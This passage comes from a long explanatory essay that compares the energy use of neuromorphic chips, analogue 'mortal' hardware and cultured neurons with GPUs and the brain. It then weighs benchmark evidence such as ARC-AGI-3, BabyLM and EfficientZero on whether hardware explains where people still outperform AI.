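The Jetson comparison is fairer for a robot or phone. Loihi 2 used about half as much energy as the Jetson per token written, but its adapted model averaged about 40% on six language tests, compared with 51% for the larger model on the Jetson. Abreu and colleagues think better training could close much of that gap.

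### The gap measured in 2022

In *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure*, Ostrau, Klarhorst and colleagues (2022) estimated how much energy several machines would need to simulate a whole brain. They assumed that each neuron connects to 2,000 others and fires four times a second. In their model, a real brain uses 21.5 joules for one second of activity. Simulating that second would take 129,000 joules on the analogue chip Spikey, 2.7 million on a gaming GPU and 29 million on SpiNNaker.

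Spikey therefore needed 6,000 times as much energy as the brain. But about 92% of that went to keeping the chip switched on. Spikey had only 384 neurons, and its manufacturing process was already very old. Ostrau and colleagues estimated that a modern version would use a fiftieth of the energy, which would still be about 120 times as much as the brain uses.

Digital spiking chips have improved greatly since SpiNNaker. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has 1.15 billion neurons. Intel rates it at up to 2,600 watts and says it can run at 20 times the brain's speed. Scaled up to 86 billion neurons, it would use about 9,700 joules to simulate one second of brain activity, or 450 times as much energy as the brain uses. This estimate is optimistic because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, far fewer than the brain has.

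The brain's energy advantage can disappear when efficiency is measured by energy per unit of output. A person's brain uses about 6 joules per word while speaking. Olin-Ammentorp found that 12 language models on recent Nvidia chips typically used less energy per word than this, helped by batching, which processes many requests together.

### Why GPUs still dominate

A spiking chip can skip little of the work in most AI software. In an ordinary transformer, most units produce a nonzero number for every token. If 90% of the inputs are active, skipping the rest saves at most 10% of the arithmetic, and sending a separate message for each active input can easily use more energy than the skipping saves. GPUs are designed for this kind of dense calculation.

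Memory is another obstacle. The fast memory that fits beside a processor needs six transistors per bit, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that it has hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. A NorthPole chip has 192 megabytes of this memory among its cores. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need about 2,600 of these chips just to store its weights, while two B300s could hold them in memory.

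Spiking networks are also harder to train. Backpropagation adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output, but a small change usually makes no difference to whether a neuron fires. Researchers get round this by treating the response as smooth during training. They often train the network on ordinary hardware and then transfer the weights to the chip, as Patel and colleagues describe, so a developer still needs GPUs. Some chips, including Loihi, can instead learn with local rules.

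Developers have also spent years building software for GPUs. Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere calls this kind of advantage the "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds partly because suitable hardware happens to exist. Science News notes that deep learning did not succeed until GPUs were available.

Spiking chips have some buyers. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*, reports that the company behind SpiNNaker2, a newer version of SpiNNaker with 152 cores per chip, has built 70,000 chips and has 30 customers.

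Finally, conventional methods are hard to beat even on small tasks. In Ostrau and colleagues' tests, a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, used 0.9 joules to solve a standard Sudoku with an ordinary algorithm, while SpiNNaker used 17 joules. On handwritten digits, Spikey used less energy per image than a small conventional AI chip (0.2 versus 0.3 millijoules) but was less accurate (85.2% versus 90.2%).

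### Mortal computation

In 2022 Hinton proposed saving power by giving up the ability to copy a trained model exactly from one machine to another, an approach called mortal computation. Each machine would learn weights that suit the quirks of its own cheap analogue parts. Those weights wouldn't work properly on another machine, so the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed.

Backpropagation is a poor fit for such a machine because it needs an accurate description of how each part behaves. Hinton suggested an alternative called the forward-forward algorithm, which trains the network on both real and made-up data. Each layer uses only its own activity to adjust its weights, so that it responds strongly to the real data and weakly to the made-up data. On small problems, Hinton found the algorithm somewhat slower than backpropagation and not quite as good with new examples.

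Spikey gives a mild example of both the problem and the benefit. Ostrau and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network in software to 90.1% accuracy. When they transferred its weights to Spikey, accuracy fell to 65.2%. Retraining with the chip itself doing the calculations raised it to 85.2%, because the weights could then adapt to that chip's quirks.

Losing the ability to make exact copies would be a serious disadvantage. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a half-terabyte model in 40 seconds. People convey only about 10 bits a second when they speak, so sending the same number of bits by speech would take almost 13,000 years. A student doesn't need every bit, and one machine can learn from another's answers, but learning this way is slower than copying and usually loses some of what the first machine learned.

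Suppose that training a digital model once takes energy T and that N devices use copies of it. Each mortal device instead learns separately with energy L, then saves energy S over its life because its hardware is more efficient. Mortal computation uses less energy overall only if

L < T/N + S.

The model in the earlier example needs 216,000 megawatt-hours of training. Divided among a million devices, that is 216 kilowatt-hours each (T/N). If a mortal device uses 20 watts less for five years, it saves about 877 kilowatt-hours (S). Each device could then use up to about 1,090 kilowatt-hours for learning, which is what a brain uses in six years. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child might stay within that limit, but one that needed today's training methods would use about 200,000 times as much.

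Thousands of digital copies can also learn from different data and combine their changes, and a safety test on one applies to all of them. For widely used AI, these benefits probably outweigh the energy that mortal hardware would save. Mortal hardware makes more sense for a simple sensor that has little to learn and must run for years on a battery. Engineers can compromise by copying a trained model to an analogue chip and briefly retraining it there, as with Spikey.

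### Neurons that play Pong

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that neurons in a dish could learn to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. Their system, DishBrain, had roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes. Electrical pulses to the cells indicated the ball's position, and the paddle moved up or down depending on which of two areas was more active. The cells received a brief, regular signal after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The researchers expected the cells to change their activity in ways that made their input more predictable.

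Cultures that received this feedback had longer rallies later in a 20-minute session than in the first five minutes. Cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback didn't improve in the same way, and neither did electrodes without living cells. This is reasonable evidence that feedback changed how the cells behaved, but the cultures still played poorly, typically hitting the ball only once or twice before missing.

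The researchers also described the cultures as sentient, by which they meant responsive to sensory input. In 2023 other scientists objected in the same journal that the experiment didn't justify calling the cultures sentient or intelligent. Changes in the cells' general excitability might also explain some of the improvement without the cells learning anything about the game.

A later study by Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the cultures with three standard deep reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error. When the programs were limited to about as many rounds as a culture played in a session, the cultures improved more. That suggests the cultures have better sample efficiency, but the test favoured them because these programs start with random weights and are designed for far more practice. Pong is also so simple that a program could learn it by adjusting a single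 number, which determines whether the paddle moves towards the ball or away from it. A fairer test would include simple programs designed to learn from little data.

Silicon chips can also learn to play Pong. Science News reports that a spiking network on the BrainScaleS-2 chip played it with a thousandth of the energy an ordinary processor needed to simulate the same network.

### Newer devices and the energy for life support

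Later devices connect to more of the tissue. In April 2026, researchers at Princeton reported growing about 70,000 neurons around a flexible three-dimensional mesh of electrodes. They recorded the cells' activity for six months and used electrical stimulation to change the strength of the connections between them. According to Princeton Engineering's *New 3D device harnesses living brain cells for computing*, the system could tell apart pairs of pulse patterns that differed in position or timing.

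The neurons served as a reservoir, according to Neuroscience News' *3D Bio-Hybrid Device Merges Neurons and Computing*. In reservoir computing, a network turns each input into a complicated pattern of activity, and a separate program learns to interpret that pattern. Many physical systems can serve as the reservoir, even a bucket of water. Success therefore doesn't show that the neurons themselves learned the task, especially when a simple program could tell the original pulses apart without the neurons.

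The same caution applies to work on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. McRae (2026) reports in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* that accuracy at recognising Braille characters reached 83% when researchers combined the responses of several organoids.

Supporters often cite the brain's low energy use. Tian-Ming Fu, one of the Princeton project's leaders, said the brain uses about a millionth as much power as today's AI on similar tasks. The earlier comparisons of finished tasks don't support such a large gap. The figure also describes a whole brain in a body, not cells in a dish.

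Cultured neurons need warmth, nutrients, waste removal and electronics. Cortical Labs sells a computer called the CL1 that contains about 800,000 of them. At the brain's average of 0.23 nanowatts per neuron, the cells would use about 0.19 milliwatts. The company said in 2025 that a rack of 30 CL1s would draw 850 to 1,000 watts, or roughly 30 watts each, which is about 160,000 times as much as the cells themselves. A person's whole body at rest uses only about five times as much energy as the brain.

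Larger cultures could share more of this equipment. *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, August 2026) reported on a rack in Singapore with 16 million human neurons, whose cells would need about 4 milliwatts by the same calculation. But thick tissue needs something like blood vessels to supply its centre, and each new culture has to learn from the beginning. Patel and colleagues, two of whom work at Cortical Labs, acknowledge that neuromorphic chips are currently more robust and easier to scale up than living neurons.

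## Whether hardware explains where people outperform AI

Until recently, people easily beat AI at learning unfamiliar games and solving simple visual puzzles, which made it natural to suspect the hardware. AI has since caught up on some of these tasks while running on the same kind of chip. Three questions help to test whether hardware explains the advantages people still have:

1. Has the gap narrowed while the hardware stayed the same kind?
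2. Does a feature of the brain help when an ordinary chip simulates it? If so, the benefit comes from the method, which software can adopt.
3. Does the feature help but take too much computation, memory or energy to use widely? In that case, hardware could explain the gap.

### Where people still lead

Vision is the best-documented case. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models tested, solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries, but only 27.5% of those about counting. The researchers had removed questions that models answered easily, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday use.

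In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models get easy questions right every time. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, all of which had tripped up at least one earlier model. The top five of 18 models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but the chance of getting all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, averaged only 86%.

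For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 92.4%. If its mistakes were random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give only

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%.

The real figure is higher because the model tends to fail the same few questions every time. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning did little to prevent this. When the researchers made Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason less, its score fell by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

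The test doesn't show that people are more consistent than AI models. Individual people got 90.8% of the questions right, less than the best models did, and nobody checked whether they would get the same question right again. They also worked without calculators. But people were most accurate on visual questions and models were least accurate on them, so vision is still an unusual weakness for AI.

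People also lead at physical work. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, AI programs controlled a simulated robot as it attempted 50 household chores. The winning program scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. People had completed the same chores by steering the same simulated robot to provide training examples, so the robot's body doesn't explain the low score. The result is a year old, and robot software is improving.

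Ordinary chips are fast enough for at least some demanding physical tasks. In 2023 a drone called Swift, which carried a small Nvidia computer, won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. It had trained for the equivalent of 23 days in a simulator, which took less than an hour on a desktop computer. A simulator for household chores is harder to build because cloth, food and cluttered drawers behave in more complicated ways than a flying drone.

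Continual learning is harder to measure. A person can keep getting better at a job for years, whereas the weights of leading language models normally stay fixed between releases. A model can keep notes and reread them, which works well for a project that lasts a few days. Few tests compare people and AI over months of the same work, so the size of people's advantage is uncertain.

### How much language a child needs

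Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is 130,000 to 470,000 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard.

The model also learned programming, law and many languages, so it had much more to learn than a child does. A fairer test is to train a model on as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, does this. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its main tracks, which limit models to 10 million or 100 million words.

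In the first contest, the best models trained on 100 million words beat some models trained on trillions of words on certain tests, mainly of grammar. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. In 2025, new training objectives and network designs again tended to produce the best models, and some entries beat the top methods from earlier years. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a further track covering English, Dutch and Chinese.

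A network running on ordinary chips can therefore learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. But these models remain far behind a 12-year-old in other ways, and many do little better than guessing on questions about how the everyday world works. The 2025 rules also let them train on the same text up to ten times.

### New games on the same kind of chip

The most dramatic recent change is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that tests how quickly a player can learn something new. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and gives no rules or goal. The player has to work these out by pressing a few keys or clicking on squares, then use them in harder levels. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each level as roughly

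(h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions that a typical successful person needed and a is the number that the AI needed. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. When the test launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%.

ARC Prize's *Results* shows that scores rose quickly after that. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

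In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the software condenses long histories to make room. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on these features tripled GPT-5.6's scores without changing the model's weights. The lower scores, which seemed to show an inability to learn, were therefore partly due to a lack of suitable memory software.

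AI can now also learn these games from less experience than people need. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI.

Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the results weaker evidence of general learning ability. *ARC-AGI-3* found evidence of such training for earlier versions of the test, which use still puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours without being told it. But training on similar games changes the data and leaves the hardware the same, so it doesn't support the idea that silicon was the obstacle.

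Newer models may also have used more computation, so the scores alone can't show how efficient silicon is. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) is a better guide. It reports that a compressed open model, running for nine hours on one workstation GPU without internet access, scored 75.56% on a contest's public leaderboard. At the GPU's limit of 600 watts, the run would use 5.4 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a brain for 11 days. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winner scored 72.56%, also with a system that can run offline.

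The games are a narrow test, since nothing moves until the player acts and the same action always has the same effect. But vision scores are rising quickly too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 30.5% of Kelly and colleagues' groups of visual questions with complete consistency. Fable 5.2, released ten weeks later, reached 62.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2%. A gap that can halve in a few months on similar chips is unlikely to come from a basic limit of silicon.

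### Human-level learning from two hours of play

Software had matched people's sample efficiency on some games years earlier. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each. The human tester used for comparison had also practised for about two hours. The usual measure is

(program's score − random score) / (person's score − random score),

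so a program that plays as well as the person gets 100%. EfficientZero's median across 26 games was 109%, which means it beat the tester on at least half of them. Its average was 194%, but a few games with very high scores raise that figure. DQN, the best-known earlier program, needed 500 times as much play to reach a similar level.

EfficientZero needed less playing experience because it did more computation, which didn't require a new type of chip. It learned a model of each game that predicted what would happen after a move, then used the model to try out moves before choosing one. It also trained repeatedly on its recorded play.

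Later programs did better with the same amount of play. In 2023 the program BBF reached human level without planning ahead. It used a larger network and regularly reset some of its weights, which helps a network keep learning. In 2024 EfficientZero V2 raised the median score to about 129% of human level and learned to control simulated robots.

These programs started with random weights, while the human tester already knew about balls, ladders and enemies, so in that sense the programs learned more from two hours of play than the person did. But each program learned only one game at a time, and the 26 games exclude some of the hardest for AI, such as Montezuma's Revenge, which gives rewards only after a long series of correct moves. EfficientZero is strong evidence that silicon can learn quickly from little data, though it does little to show that silicon can do so in all the situations people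 can.

### Brain features that help on ordinary chips

Several features of the brain have already helped when copied in software on ordinary computers, including the replacement of little-used units and a separate probability for each connection that it will transmit a signal.

Sparse activity may help language models learn new facts while forgetting less. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues used a model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for each word. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they taught a model the same facts by adjusting all of its weights.

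The hippocampus, which can learn a place from a single event, also has sparse activity. If sparse activity partly explains why people remember so well, software can get much of the benefit without the brain's chemistry.

A brain feature that doesn't help in software is harder to interpret. It may have nothing to do with the human advantage, or the researchers may have copied it badly or chosen an unsuitable task. Short-term synaptic memory, for example, can't show much benefit on a series of unrelated photographs. Using living neurons avoids inaccurate copying, but when a culture of them improves at Pong, researchers can't tell from that alone which of its many features made the difference.

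### Knowledge that people start with

People may need little data because they inherit useful brain structure. The essay in The Transmitter on what brains can teach AI calls this inheritance a "genomic bottleneck", because the plan for a brain has to fit in a small genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 0.8 gigabytes. By the earlier estimate, the brain's synapses can hold 25 to 59 terabytes, at least 30,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection, but it can contain rules for building useful circuits.

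In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Anthony Zador and colleagues showed that this kind of compression can work in artificial networks. They used a small network to generate the weights of a much larger one. Even after heavy compression, the larger network could do much of its task before any training of its own.

Other evidence shows how much people rely on what they already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise things such as ladders and enemies. The rules stayed the same, but people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of about 2. The players may have gained some of this knowledge in childhood, so the experiment doesn't show how much they inherited.

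Prior knowledge also makes a large difference to AI. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, and it scored 44% on the oldest version of ARC. Leading models, which were first trained on enormous amounts of other data, score 98.5%, though on a different set of puzzles.

But an animal's early vision may not need much inherited knowledge. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood compared transformers with newborn chicks that had seen only one object in their lives. The researchers simulated what the chicks saw and trained the transformers on those images. Like the chicks, the transformers learned to recognise the object from new angles. The task was simple, but the result is direct evidence that a brain isn't always more sample-efficient than a network with the same experience.

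### Experience beyond words

Counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the 2 million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second. That adds up to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10¹³ bytes at about 4 bytes per token. By this measure, children learn from about twice as much data as this language model did.

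A small part of this experience is enough to learn some words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and on a transcript of what people said. The recordings covered about 1% of the child's waking hours. Given an object's name, the network chose the right picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

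However, the amount of visual data can't explain why children learn language from so few words. Much of the data is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to speak well. Adding pictures hasn't helped much in the BabyLM Challenge either, since no entry in the 2024 track for text and images beat the organisers' models.

Children also choose what to look at, ask questions and get replies, whereas a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. Changing the text isn't enough to reproduce this kind of learning. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that models trained only on conversation did worse on most of the standard BabyLM tests, though they were good at predicting replies. During their initial training, these models read other people's conversations but didn't take part in any, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more active role would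 help.

### Training that wastes data

Language models may need so much text partly because developers have had little reason to use less. For years, giving a model more text was cheaper than training it more intensively on the same text.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues studied how to train models when data is scarce but computation is plentiful. They trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, used bigger networks and averaged the predictions of several. They estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much text to do as well. A single smaller network trained to imitate the group kept most of the benefit.

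A fivefold saving is small next to a gap of more than 100,000-fold, but it came from fairly simple changes. Together with the BabyLM results, it shows that part of the gap is due to how developers train models.

Fixed weights are probably a smaller part of the explanation than they seem. Frieder's system learned each new game without changing its weights, by testing ideas about the rules and saving its findings to files. Changing the weights can still help. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how extra training on each test's own examples helped a system reach 53.5% on the first version of ARC in 2024, when most language models did poorly. Written notes also suit facts and rules better than skills such as handling a slippery plate, which are hard to put into words.

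All these explanations have some support, and none of them requires a brain's chemistry. Prior knowledge is the best-supported explanation for fast learning of new tasks, because both people and AI do much worse without it. But unless much of that knowledge is innate, it doesn't explain why a child learns a first language from so few words, and nobody has shown how much is innate.

### The strongest case for hardware

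Several of these improvements use more computation for each piece of experience, which suggests a better argument that hardware explains people's advantage. A brain can continually adjust a vast number of connections using almost no energy, while a chip that did the same might use too much power to be practical.

Suppose a machine had as many weights as the brain has synapses, about 10¹⁴, and learned all day from one person's life. Reading and rewriting every 4-bit weight once a second would move 10¹⁴ bytes. At the earlier figure of 0.16 nanojoules per byte, this takes

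10¹⁴ × 0.16 × 10⁻⁹ = 16,000 watts,

or 800 times the brain's power.

Current training methods would need even more memory. Small adjustments disappear when a program rounds them to 4 bits, so training typically uses about 16 bytes per weight. The machine would then need 1,600 terabytes of memory, or about 5,600 B300 chips, which together can draw up to 7.8 megawatts. Many users couldn't share these chips through batching, because each learner's weights would be different. A million such machines would need about twice as much electricity as the world uses.

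A synapse stores its strength and changes it in the same place, so it avoids moving data back and forth between memory and a processor. This difference could also affect which ideas researchers discover. If human-like learning depends on constant small changes across a huge memory, the right algorithm would be hard to test on current chips, and researchers might conclude that no such algorithm exists.

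The best reply is that a learner doesn't have to change every connection all the time. If only 1% of neurons are active at once, an experience affects about one in 10,000 of the connections between neurons. The machine above would then need only 1.6 watts to move the data, plus the power to keep its memory running. Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests that changing a small part of a model can be enough to teach it new facts.

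AI can also avoid the problem in ways a brain can't. It already does a lot of skilled work with about 1% as many weights as the brain has synapses. It can save the day's experience and learn from it overnight, when a data centre has spare capacity. If thousands of copies do the same job, one round of learning can improve them all.

This reply is convincing for office work, where different users need much of the same knowledge. It's less convincing for a household robot that has to adapt to one home without a fast connection to a data centre. Even there, the argument assumes that the robot would need to adjust a brain-sized memory continuously, which nobody has tested.

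### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test is to add one feature of the brain to a neural network, keep the training data the same, and measure both the improvement and the resources it requires.

| Effect on the task | Cost on an ordinary chip | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | Any | This version of the feature doesn't explain the human lead |
| Clear improvement | Affordable | The brain has a better method, which software can adopt |
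| Clear improvement | Too high to use widely | Hardware could explain the lead |

The network without the feature should also get extra computation, to test whether that helps just as much. So far, the best-supported examples fall in the middle row. An example in the bottom row would be the best evidence for the hardware explanation, especially if a chip with the feature built in could do the task within a normal power budget.

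To separate experience from innate structure, researchers could record most of a child's early life, with the family's consent, and train networks on the full recording. If a network with no built-in knowledge learned to speak roughly as well as the child, neither inherited structure nor special chemistry would be necessary. If it failed, researchers could add simple built-in preferences, such as one for faces, and see how much they helped. A serious weakness of this method is that a network trained on a recording can't choose where to look or what to ask. The experiments with chicks could avoid this by letting a simulated animal move around.

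For household work, people could steer a real robot using only its cameras and touch sensors. If they still did far better than the software, the problem would be the software's control or knowledge rather than the robot's body. If they struggled too, better hands and sensors would matter more than better software. Repeating *Humanity's First Exam* with people who answer every question four times would show whether they are more consistent than AI.

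The hardest claim to test is that people learn better over long periods because their synapses never stop changing. Researchers could give people and AI systems the same unfamiliar job for six months. One version of the AI would keep its weights fixed and rely on notes, another would update its weights every night, and a third would update them after every task. If nightly updates worked as well as constant ones, the job would not require constant updates. If only the constantly updated version matched people's performance, and its updates used far too much power, that would be the first clear evidence for the hardware explanation.
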